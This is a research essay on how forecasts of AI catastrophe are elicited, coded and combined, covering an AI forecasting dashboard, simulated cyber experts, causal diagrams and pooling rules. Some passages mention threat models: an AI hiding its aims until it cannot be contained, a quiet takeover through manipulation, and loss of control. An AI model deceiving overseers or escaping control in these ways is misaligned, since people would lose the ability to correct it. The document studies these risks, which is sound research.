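The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of forecasts by leading language models, updated weekly. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The dashboard started in September 2026 with four models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Its headline figures are the models' median probabilities of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills at least 10% of humanity. The institute compares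 these figures with the answers of its expert panel, LEAP, to a similar question.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The dashboard's estimate for the period up to 2030 is 0.47%, about a twentieth of the 10% in Kauk's study. The two figures are compatible because Kauk's question had no deadline. Moving the dashboard's deadline from 2030 to 2100 raises its estimate by 3.4 in log-odds, to more than 10%.

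The difference in events could make either estimate higher. The dashboard's threshold, killing a tenth of humanity, is easier to reach than killing everyone. But Kauk's question also counted permanent disempowerment, which might kill nobody.

The dashboard also differs from Kauk's study in using only the most capable language models and letting them search the web. The choice of models probably doesn't explain the dashboard's lower figures, because the more expensive models in Kauk's study gave higher estimates. Web searches could raise or lower the figures, and they may lead the models to the same expert surveys that people then compare their estimates with.

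For 2050, the dashboard's four forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a spread of 1.7 in log-odds, as wide as the range that contained 90% of the answers in Kauk's study. Language models may agree on 10% partly because they have seen so many answers to that question. To find out how much each difference matters, researchers could give the same models both definitions of the event with each deadline, with and without web access.

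The dashboard's forecasters may also expect faster progress in AI than the LEAP experts. Their estimates for 2050 and 2100 are close to those the experts gave when told to assume rapid progress. The dashboard's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 19%, and AI accounts for about 65% of that. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median LEAP expert attributed 67% of the risk to AI if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

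Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, values the dashboard's forecasts of smaller losses of money or life because we can observe these losses and they may tell us something about larger ones. That is reasonable, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions barely correlated with estimates of long-range risk. The long-range figures may also be unstable. The dashboard gave 6% for 2050, and about two weeks later Harford reported its figure as less than 5%.

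### Simulated experts on cyber risk

Murray and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts and estimate each parameter of a ransomware model that SaferAI had built from human experts' estimates. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's.

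The simulated experts' estimates varied less than those of the real experts. The simulated experts also sometimes expected a more capable AI system to help attackers less than a weaker one would. The human experts became more uncertain as they considered more capable AI, but the simulated ones showed no clear trend in uncertainty. A second round of answers didn't improve the results.

The language model's ranges also caused a problem in the scenarios that had no human panel. In two of these, the risk model implied that current AI reduces the expected damage. The language model's output included the argument that AI tools could hinder attackers, but it also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which removed some of the most damaging possibilities and lowered the average.

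Murray and colleagues suspected that language models are generally cautious in these estimates. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 and found that caution varies between language models. Both models' probability estimates tracked the human medians well. The table shows the medians for two quantities when attackers have the most capable AI system in the exercise.

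| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The product of Opus 4.1's estimates is 13 times the human experts' and 19 times GPT-5.1's. Yet both language models mentioned the same kinds of limits on attackers, including law enforcement and a saturated market, in all their final explanations for these quantities.

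Lorenz and Fritz also had a language model check 1,862 explanations, written by people and by the simulated experts, for 11 patterns of reasoning, such as naming a technical limit, arguing from the attacker's point of view and admitting uncertainty. GPT-5.1's explanations were three times as long as the human ones and used every pattern more often. But after Lorenz and Fritz allowed for the panel and the question, the patterns accounted for only about 2% more of the variation in estimates. This is some evidence that fuller explanations don't reliably go with higher or lower estimates. The evidence is indirect, because people can leave most of what they know out of a short note, and the check didn't count pathways or the connections between them.

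One disagreement between the human and simulated experts came from an ambiguous line in the worksheet for ransom payments. The worksheet listed an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay, and a payment rate of 30%. The human experts started from $550,000, as the organisers intended, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. In Opus 4.1's panel, the only simulated expert who had read the question correctly gave $575,000, then dropped to $275,000 after seeing the others' lower estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz made the wording explicit, every simulated expert started close to $550,000.

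### Questions with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz also tested the simulated panels on results they could check. They hid an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from other systems' scores. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for a guess based on the mean of the other scores. The models did much worse when asked to recall scores from memory, so their estimates weren't just memorized scores. But the true score fell within the simulated experts' stated ranges in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

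In these tests, the panels had similar systems to use for comparison. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study of melting ice sheets with two language models, the models' medians for 2300 differed by a factor of up to 2.6. Existential risk is even further from anything a forecaster can check.

In July 2026, the accuracy of several AI systems on ordinary forecasting questions was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The comparison relies on extrapolation because the Institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

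In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks how far this skill extends. About a year earlier, the Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else happens first. The cyber parameters and many of the steps in arguments about AI catastrophe are conditional. Both human and AI forecasters have also underestimated progress in AI. AI solved a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in 2026, though that summer both groups had given this only a 5% chance of happening that year.

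### Why simulated experts don't explain human disagreement

Simulated experts reproduce people's average answers better than their disagreements, which we want to explain. Five experts simulated by one language model are closer to one respondent than to five. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware exercise, different experts simulated by the same language model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same expert simulated by two language models differed by 4.8. After the panels exchanged views, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points.

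Telling a language model to be an expert doesn't give it an expert's knowledge. For an earlier study of malware, Lorenz and Fritz replaced five simulated security specialists with five identical simulated superforecasters. The average estimates changed by only 2 or 3 percentage points, while two human panels that answered the same questions differed by 16.6 points. The simulated specialists and superforecasters had the same training and differed only in their instructions, whereas real specialists have usually spent years learning things that superforecasters haven't.

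Language models could still help researchers plan experiments on people. Researchers could ask a model to describe ways AI might cause a catastrophe, ways people might prevent one, or something unrelated, and then give a probability. Each run would start afresh, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. Kauk's 3,330 queries cost about $35, so it would be cheap to test many versions of the experiment and to vary the number of pathways separately from the connections between them. The results would apply only to language models until someone repeated the best versions with human experts.

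## Recording each expert's model during elicitation

A probability doesn't show how the expert arrived at it. If organisers suspect that some experts gave low estimates because they overlooked a route to catastrophe, they can't confirm this or work out how much to adjust for it from the estimates alone. They have to record each expert's model while they collect the estimates. Whoever codes the models shouldn't see the estimates, because knowing that an expert answered 40% may lead them to read more danger into the explanation.

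### Sorting terms into piles

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project aimed to map the debates about AI catastrophe as a diagram of hypotheses and the links between them. Its members first wanted to know whether experts meant the same things by the same words, so they tried pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. Participants get cards with terms related to AI and AI safety, and group them in whatever way seems useful. They can copy a card that fits in two groups, or add a card for a missing term. As they sort, the interviewer asks what the terms mean to them, why they put certain cards together, and whether other people would agree.

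One disputed term is "mesa-optimizer", roughly an AI system that pursues a goal it acquired during training. If researchers ask whether mesa-optimizers will emerge, people with different definitions will answer different questions. People who aren't already worried about the risk may be unable to answer, which would bias the results.

When project members described this work, they had tested pile sorting only among themselves and had no good way to summarise the results other than discussing them at length. Piles also don't show which causal links an expert believes in. Someone who groups "arms race" with "safety testing" may think that competing companies will skip tests, or just see both as company behaviour. Pile sorting is therefore most useful at the start of an interview, as a check on vocabulary.

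### Drawing the model

A causal diagram shows what an expert thinks leads to what. In *Consensus in Software Engineering* (2018), 60 academics at a conference laid arrow cards between concepts such as financial risk and software complexity, then put a number on each arrow to show the direction and strength of the effect. In *Developing shared qualitative models for complex systems*, people drew their own diagrams before working as a group, and also rated how confident they were that each link existed. Confidence ratings would be useful for AI risk, where many arrows are guesses.

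Organisers have to decide whether to supply the concepts. M-Tool, a program for drawing these diagrams, gives everyone the same set, which makes the results easy to compare. According to *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)*, only 12 of 554 interview statements involved a concept outside the set. But a ready-made list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe would draw experts' attention to some they hadn't considered, and this unpacking could change their estimates. For AI risk, it is therefore better to have experts supply their own concepts.

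The diagrams people draw may not match what they believe. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes an experiment in which people spent 100 rounds learning how three variables affected each other. Participants then gave probabilities for what would happen if someone changed each variable, and drew a diagram. The probabilities predicted their later choices well, but the diagrams predicted neither the choices nor the probabilities.

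This may be partly because researchers and the people who draw the diagrams interpret them differently. A researcher takes a missing arrow to mean that one factor has no direct effect on another, but the person who drew the diagram may not have thought about that link. An interviewer can ask about a few missing arrows once the expert has finished. Asking about all of them is impractical, since even six factors have 30 possible arrows, and would suggest new links to the expert.

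### Counting paths in experts' explanations

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the richness of experts' models, though on a subject far from AI risk. The researchers asked 73 scholars which features of an academic paper, such as its field or its share of female authors, best predict whether it discusses racial or gender inequality. The scholars explained their answers and typed out causal diagrams. The researchers then counted each diagram's paths, the length of its longest path, and its latent variables (unmeasured factors added to explain an effect). The average diagram had about five paths and two latent variables.

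The 17 scholars who had published on inequality didn't draw more detailed diagrams than the others. For racial inequality, both groups averaged 5.2 paths, and the 17 scholars had slightly fewer latent variables (1.7 versus 2.3). If the same is true of AI, we can learn little about how detailed a person's model is from their job or publications.

Diagrams with more paths were rated higher for quality, but the people who drew them didn't make more accurate predictions. Coders should therefore count the parts of an explanation instead of judging how impressive it is. The result is also a reason not to assume that a more detailed model produces a better estimate, although predicting patterns in published papers is very different from estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

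*Ecosystems in the Mind*, which analyses people's causal maps of a Turkish wetland, warns that the counts also depend on the length of the interview and the interviewer's skill, so every expert should get the same amount of time and the same prompts.

### A coding scheme applied to two invented experts

The simplest measure of a model's complexity is the number of factors plus the number of links, which *Cognitive Assistance for Inquiry-Based Modeling* (2022) uses for students' models. Very different models of AI risk can get almost the same score, as an example with two hypothetical experts shows.

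Invented expert A thinks companies will race to release AI systems. Racing will make them cut back on testing, and it will weaken regulation, which will reduce testing further. With less testing, companies will release systems with goals nobody intended. These systems will take control of vital infrastructure and cause a catastrophe.

Hypothetical expert B thinks that terrorists could use AI to make a pathogen, that AI errors could start a nuclear war, and that an AI system could escape human control. But B expects DNA order screening to stop most pathogens, and commanders to keep AI out of launch decisions.

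| | Invented expert A | Invented expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Factors, including catastrophe | 6 | 6 |
| Links | 6 | 5 |
| Factors plus links | 12 | 11 |
| Density (links as a share of possible links) | 20% | 17% |
| Longest chain, in links | 5 | 2 |
| Separate routes to catastrophe | 1 | 3 |
| Safeguards | 0 | 2 |
| Opposing arguments stated, out of five | 1 | 4 |

Routes count as separate if they share no factor except the catastrophe. A's diagram has two routes, but both start with racing and pass through reduced testing, so they count as one. If companies stopped racing, A's whole argument would lose its starting point, while no single favorable development would remove more than one of B's routes.

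To score the last row, organisers ask people who disagree with the expert to list their five main arguments in advance. The expert then writes the best case for that side, and a coder counts how many of the five it includes. For a stricter test, organisers could mix the expert's version with versions written by real supporters of that side and see whether other supporters can pick it out. The count of arguments helps distinguish experts who reject an argument from experts who have never heard it. More information might change the second group's estimates, but there is no reason to expect it to change the first group's.

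### Whether coders agree

Coders agree almost perfectly when they only have to copy a finished diagram. For *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), a second person independently transcribed 37 published causal diagrams. Agreement was 0.99 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Turning prose into a diagram is much less reliable. Ambuehl and colleagues report a study in which people explained in writing why inflation had risen, and two research assistants converted the answers into diagrams. If one assistant found a link, there was a 77% chance that the other did too. Their diagrams were identical for 51% of the answers, but when one assistant's diagram included an indirect effect, the other's matched it only 21% of the time. So coders may be fairly good at identifying which factors a person mentions,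 but much worse at recording how the factors connect.

Li and colleagues used a language model to count the paths in participants' diagrams, and it agreed almost perfectly with a human coder on a small subsample. But the participants had already typed out the arrows, so the task was closer to copying than to interpreting prose. According to *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), there is no standard way to measure agreement between coders who draw diagrams from prose.

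An interviewer can avoid much of this problem by drawing the diagram during the conversation and having the expert correct it. For written explanations, several coders should score each one separately. If each coder's scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the coders' errors are independent, the average of three coders' scores has a reliability of 0.75.

No one appears to have tested how well coders agree when they classify experts' explanations of AI risk. The MIT Delphi study would be good material for a first test, because its experts wrote comments alongside their ratings. Saeri and colleagues published excerpts without showing which expert wrote them, so only they could match the comments to the estimates.

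### Keeping a disagreement visible

Once two experts' models are written down, organisers can see whether the experts disagree about a number in the model or about the model's structure. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) made this comparison in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, for a published dispute between Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

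Their model is a fault tree with six conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe. They set three of the conditions to 100% because the dispute wasn't about those three. The table shows the other three.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Probability (Bostrom) | Probability (Goertzel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | It hides its aims until it is too strong to stop | It gives itself away before it learns to deceive | 60% | 50% |
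| People fail to give it safe goals | Human values are extremely hard to teach | They are harder to teach than most concepts, but not extremely hard | 90% | 40% |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | It protects whatever goals it has | Superintelligent minds tend towards shared values | 95% | 50% |
| All three | | | 51% | 10% |

Baum and colleagues chose these numbers themselves, with low confidence, to represent the two men's arguments. They also say the totals are probably too high, because it isn't certain that anyone will build such an AI.

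Still, the table shows that, on a logarithmic scale, half of the difference between the totals comes from disagreement about whether people can give AI safe goals, two fifths from whether AI would improve its own goals, and a tenth from containment. With limited time to talk, Bostrom and Goertzel should probably focus on whether AI can learn human values.

Averaging would hide this. Baum and colleagues weighted the two positions on each condition by how plausible they found them, and got a total of 25%. They mostly sided with Goertzel on the first two conditions and with Bostrom on the last, so the 25% reflects a combination of views that neither man holds. Equal weights on each condition give 26%, while averaging the two totals gives 31%. The two results differ because Bostrom's probability is higher on all three conditions, and averaging each condition separately loses that pattern.

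The two men also disagree about how the conditions are connected. Bostrom favoured isolating the AI, and even the scientists working on it, while Goertzel thought contact with people would make it safer. Baum and colleagues point out that isolation makes containment easier but may prevent the AI from learning human values. So Goertzel's diagram needs an arrow from isolation to the AI's goals, which Bostrom's may not have. Averaging their probabilities for unsafe goals wouldn't show that Goertzel's depends on how isolated the AI is. Organisers should instead publish both diagrams, mark the arrows that differ, and calculate a total from each.

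### A question sequence

Organisers should first test the questions on a few people who think aloud while answering, as Saeri and colleagues did with six experts. The main interview could then have six steps.

| Step | What the expert does |
|---|---|
| 1. Direct estimate | Gives the lowest, highest and most likely value for the probability of a defined event by a set date |
| 2. Own model | Describes how the event could happen, starting from a blank page |
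| 3. Paths to safety | Adds what could prevent or stop it, then states the best case against their own view |
| 4. Decomposed estimate | Gives a probability for each step of their own model, assuming the earlier steps have happened |
| 5. Remainder | Estimates the chance of the event happening in some way they haven't listed |
| 6. Reconciliation | Compares the direct and decomposed totals and says which they stand by |

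The direct estimate comes first because any later question could change it. It is the only record of what the expert believed on arrival and the only answer that organisers can compare with those from ordinary surveys.

Experts should be able to give probabilities below 1% as "1 in X", because the difference between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000 is harder to overlook than the difference between 0.05% and 0.005%. The form should show every answer both ways. It should not give examples of rare events, because such examples may have helped to lower the public's estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's test of question formats.

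In the second step, the interviewer uses only neutral prompts, such as "What would lead to that?" and "Is there another way it could happen?" *Mapping the Complexity of Suicide by Combining Participatory Modeling and Network Science* suggests checking the resulting map for very short chains and missing feedback loops. A very short chain may mean the expert hasn't fully explained an argument. An example of a feedback loop in AI is that an accident might lead to stricter rules, which would make further accidents less likely.

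Elicitation starts with the expert's own model because a standard one may not fit it. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project turned Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model. When a project member discussed it with research fellows at a workshop, they found that the premise of a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural halfway point for some kinds of takeover, such as a quiet one through manipulation and economic pressure. Someone who expects a quiet takeover could still assign a probability to that premise, but the number wouldn't correspond to anything in their own model.

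Interviewers can use the bow-tie diagram from safety engineering to record paths to safety. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the event at the centre of the diagram is people losing control of a powerful AI agent. Possible causes are on the left, with barriers such as tests for abnormal behaviour, and possible consequences are on the right, with barriers such as an international shutdown plan. An expert who fills in both sides has to consider what could still prevent a catastrophe after control is lost.

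The interviewer should ask about the remainder separately because people tend to forget causes that aren't listed, as the pruned fault trees showed. Adding the remainder can only raise the total, so the interviewer should also ask whether safeguards the expert hasn't listed should lower any of the probabilities.

The two invented experts show why reconciliation matters. Suppose A gives the five steps in the main chain probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50%, 30% and 50%. After allowing for the safeguards, B gives the three routes probabilities of 1%, 0.5% and 2% and treats the routes as independent.

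| | Invented expert A | Invented expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 20% | 0.5% |
| Listed routes | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Unlisted routes | 1% | 1% |
| Decomposed total | 6.3% | 4.4% |

The gap between A and B shrinks from 3.9 to 0.4 in log-odds. Someone who saw only the decomposed totals would think A and B nearly agree, though the format alone may have produced that agreement. A may not have allowed for how strongly the steps are linked, or may have first answered 20% because the story was convincing. B may have forgotten a route at first, or may have rounded tiny probabilities up to 1%. The interviewer should ask which explanation is right and keep all the answers, including any new total, alongside the first estimate.

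### Randomising the order

If everyone answers in the same order, organisers can't tell whether an estimate changed because of the added detail or because the expert had more time to think. They could randomly divide experts into three groups. One would give a direct estimate immediately, one would describe routes to catastrophe first, and one would describe safeguards first. Everyone would then complete the remaining steps. Comparing the groups' first estimates would show how much each kind of detail affects them, with no earlier estimate to influence the experts.

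This takes a large panel. If estimates vary as much as they did in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, splitting LEAP's 339 experts into three groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of about 0.9 in log-odds, such as 5% against 11%. With 20 experts split into two groups, the difference would have to be about 3.0, such as 1% against 17%, to have the same chance of being detected. Smaller projects could use the same questions and combine their data.

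The experiment measures the effect of describing a model, not of having one. An expert who has thought about 20 routes for years may not change their estimate after listing them. Organisers can also check whether people with higher richness scores gave higher first estimates, but this would only show a correlation, with the same selection problem as the surveys.

### Fatigue, anchoring and the interviewer's influence

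A full interview is demanding. The scholars in Li and colleagues' study spent a median of 2.15 hours on their task, and they could be named as co-authors. Murray and colleagues let their cybersecurity experts answer in their own time, partly to avoid tiring them. Tired experts may list fewer routes, and a coder would then mistake the short list for a sign of a simple model. To save time, experts could give probabilities only for the three routes they consider most likely and include the rest in the remainder. Organisers could also interview a random sample of the panel in full and ask everyone else for a direct estimate and a short explanation.

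Asking for a direct estimate first also creates a risk of anchoring. An expert who has answered 20% may adjust the probabilities of the individual steps until they multiply to 20%. Asking for the lowest and highest values before the best guess, as Morgan and the IDEA protocol do, may help a little. The form shouldn't show a running total, and a break of a few days before the fourth step would make the first answer harder to remember. Comparing the randomised groups provides a check, because anchoring is likely if people who gave a direct estimate at the very start have decomposed totals closer to their direct estimates than the others do.

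Interviewers can also unintentionally lead experts towards the interviewer's own model. Even a neutral question about a missing arrow suggests that the arrow might belong there. Coders should therefore record what the expert volunteered separately from what the expert added after a prompt, and use only the volunteered parts to measure richness. Organisers should assign interviewers at random, because then if one interviewer's experts consistently describe more routes than another's, the difference probably comes from the interviewers.

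## Weighting and combining the estimates afterwards

Organisers who have recorded how detailed each expert's model is can give more weight to experts with more detailed models, give them less, or weight everyone equally and report the groups separately. They also need a rule for combining the estimates, and the choice of rule can change the result greatly. With equal weights, the overall estimates from the 12 outside reviewers of Carlsmith's argument combine to 17% under one common rule and 1.3% under another.

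### The case for each policy

Estimates from people with more detailed models deserve more weight if the detail keeps them from overlooking routes to catastrophe. In the fault-tree experiments, people barely allowed for causes that were missing from the diagram, so someone who has thought of only one route may badly underestimate the others. Someone who has worked out the steps can also tell which steps a piece of news affects and how much it should change the overall probability.

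Estimates from experts with detailed models deserve less weight if the detail mostly reflects how worried those experts already were. Few people spend months working out how AI could kill everyone unless they find it fairly likely, so giving more weight to detailed models would partly mean giving more weight to people who were already worried. Detail can also make a story more convincing than it should be, as it did for the forecasters who were asked about an invasion of Poland.

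Either policy needs a measure of richness that counts safeguards as well as dangers, as the coding scheme for the two invented experts does.

Equal weights make sense if nobody knows how the richness of an expert's model relates to accuracy. The only direct evidence so far is from Li and colleagues, whose participants didn't predict better if their diagrams had more paths. Reporting each group's estimates separately preserves disagreements that an average would hide. In the 2023 project, the median was 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. The average of these medians, about 10%, is far from what either group typically believed.

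### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Nobody has scored AI forecasters by how detailed their models are, so track records can test these policies only indirectly, mostly by comparing people who know AI well with people who don't.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Developments that the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

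| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
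| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Problems | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still missed. He blames this partly on doubting that a recent acceleration would last and partly on misreading how scores rise. On many tests, going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%, so a score that has just doubled from a low level can soon double again. Neither mistake came from using a model with too few steps.

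These results count against giving AI experts less weight on questions about AI progress. They are weaker evidence for giving weight to the detail of an expert's model, since company leaders may have done well because they had seen unreleased systems. The last row also shows that AI researchers can be far off despite knowing how AI systems work, since most of them misjudged how soon one would solve a famous problem.

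Earlier forecasts give a more mixed picture of expertise. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the forecasters expected the best score on the MATH test to reach 12.7% by June 2022, and it reached 50.3%. Steinhardt thought the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse. One person had told Steinhardt's group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

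A year later, Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reported that the AI experts from the 2022 tournament did better than the superforecasters. Steinhardt suggests that the experts improved because they were now making formal predictions with some money at stake, whereas the earlier impression of them came from hallway conversations. If so, how organisers ask for forecasts may affect experts' accuracy as much as what the experts know.

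Steinhardt also came closer to testing a rich model by publishing the reasons for a forecast and later checking them one by one. Steinhardt listed several ways scores on MATH could improve and suggested that together they might add 14 percentage points. The actual gain was 18 points, and most of the listed improvements happened. But Steinhardt had forgotten that developers would also train larger models on more data, and that a new system might be worse than its predecessor in some respects. Mistakes like these can cancel out and leave the total correct, so organisers who want to reward rich models should score the parts of a forecast as well as the total.

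*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a very detailed scenario in which AI takes over much of AI research. Two of its authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland, gave two of the three highest totals among Carlsmith's reviewers. Todd puts actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, found that OpenAI's yearly revenue rate had reached about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion, but that the company's valuation was behind schedule. The length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace. There are two figures because the graph first published contained an error. A detailed model can therefore forecast well, but the extra detail also leaves more room for mistakes.

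Track records on AI progress are most relevant to the parts of a risk estimate that depend on progress. If all of Carlsmith's reviewers became certain of the first premise, that people could build the systems in question by 2070, and changed nothing else, their median total would rise from 2.8% to about 10%. These track records are much less informative about how well someone can judge whether governments would respond in time or whether people could regain control. It would be reasonable to give AI specialists more weight on whether people could build the systems, but not on the other two questions.

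Equal weighting also has a good record. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of all participants' forecasts in the 2022 tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. But a median removes only errors that differ between people. If nearly everyone underestimates how fast AI will progress, the median forecast will be too slow as well, like the Hypermind forecast for MATH.

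### Cooke's method

Organisers could ignore people's job titles and how detailed their models are, and instead weight them by how well they answer test questions. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the best-known way of doing this in a 1991 book. Experts answer the questions of interest and usually at least ten "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

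If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest value, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss these shares by at least as much as this expert did. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cutoff.

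The table shows two invented experts who answer ten seed questions.

| | Careful expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 1 | 3 |
| Share of the weight, with no cutoff | over 99% | under 1% |

The second expert's ranges are much narrower, but six of the ten true answers fall outside them. The scoring is designed to penalize such misses heavily, because a narrow range is useful only if it tends to contain the true answer.

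Cooke's method works best when people who do well on the seed questions also do well on the real ones. Volcanologists can answer seed questions about past eruptions, which resemble the one they are trying to forecast. For AI catastrophe, organisers would have to use questions about test scores, company revenue or smaller accidents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the field has few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-range risk, so weighting forecasters by accuracy would probably have barely changed the groups' risk estimates.

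People who disagree about the distant future can also make similar predictions about the next year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Three quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies' revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

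Those who expected such AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that some people expect it later because they doubt that test scores show much about how useful AI is in practice, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. Test scores would not settle that disagreement, so neither would weighting people's estimates by how well they predict test scores.

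Forecasts of the catastrophe itself can't provide the missing evidence in time. If we ignore other dangers, the worried group's median implies about an 80% chance that humanity survives until 2100, and the sceptics' median implies 99.9%. Survival would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the worried group by about 170 to 1, but there might be nobody left to change the weights. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes a warning that forecasts on Metaculus are probably too optimistic because a forecaster's points won't matter if everyone is dead.

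### Three pooling rules

Whatever weights organisers choose, they still need a formula. Suppose *n* people give the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, all with equal weight. The arithmetic mean is

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The median is the middle probability after sorting, or halfway between the two middle ones if *n* is even. For the geometric mean of odds, organisers convert each probability to odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), and calculate

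*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The pooled probability is then *O*/(1 + *O*). This is the same as averaging the log-odds and converting the result back to a probability.

The table applies the rules to the 12 reviewers' stated totals. It treats Soares's "above 77%" as 77% and the computer scientist's "below 0.001%" as 0.001%.

| Rule | All 12 reviewers | Without the two smallest totals |
|---|---|---|
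| Arithmetic mean | 17% | 20% |
| Median | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 7.4% |

The arithmetic mean is the right choice if exactly one reviewer's model is correct and each is equally likely to be correct. It depends mostly on the highest estimates. Those from Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland account for about 85% of the 17% mean, while changing Thorstad's estimate from 0.00002% to 0.1% would make almost no difference.

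That change would double the geometric mean of odds, from 1.3% to 2.6%. This rule suits people who have seen much the same evidence and whose errors are about equally likely to be too high or too low in log-odds. It also handles new evidence consistently, because if a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too. That isn't generally true of the arithmetic mean. But the rule is sensitive to tiny probabilities even when they aren't meant literally, so someone who writes 0.00002% to mean "practically impossible" has far more influence on the result than someone who writes 0.1% to mean the same thing.

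The median depends only on the one or two middle estimates and the order of the rest. It is a good choice if organisers think that very high and very low answers show which side someone is on but not how far out the truth is. But in a small panel it can change sharply when a few people join or leave the middle. Here, leaving out two reviewers more than doubles it.

Dropping the two lowest answers but keeping the two highest tests how sensitive the combined estimate is to the low answers, but it isn't a recommended correction. Organisers who want to exclude extreme answers should choose a rule before they see the estimates and apply it to both the highest and lowest answers.

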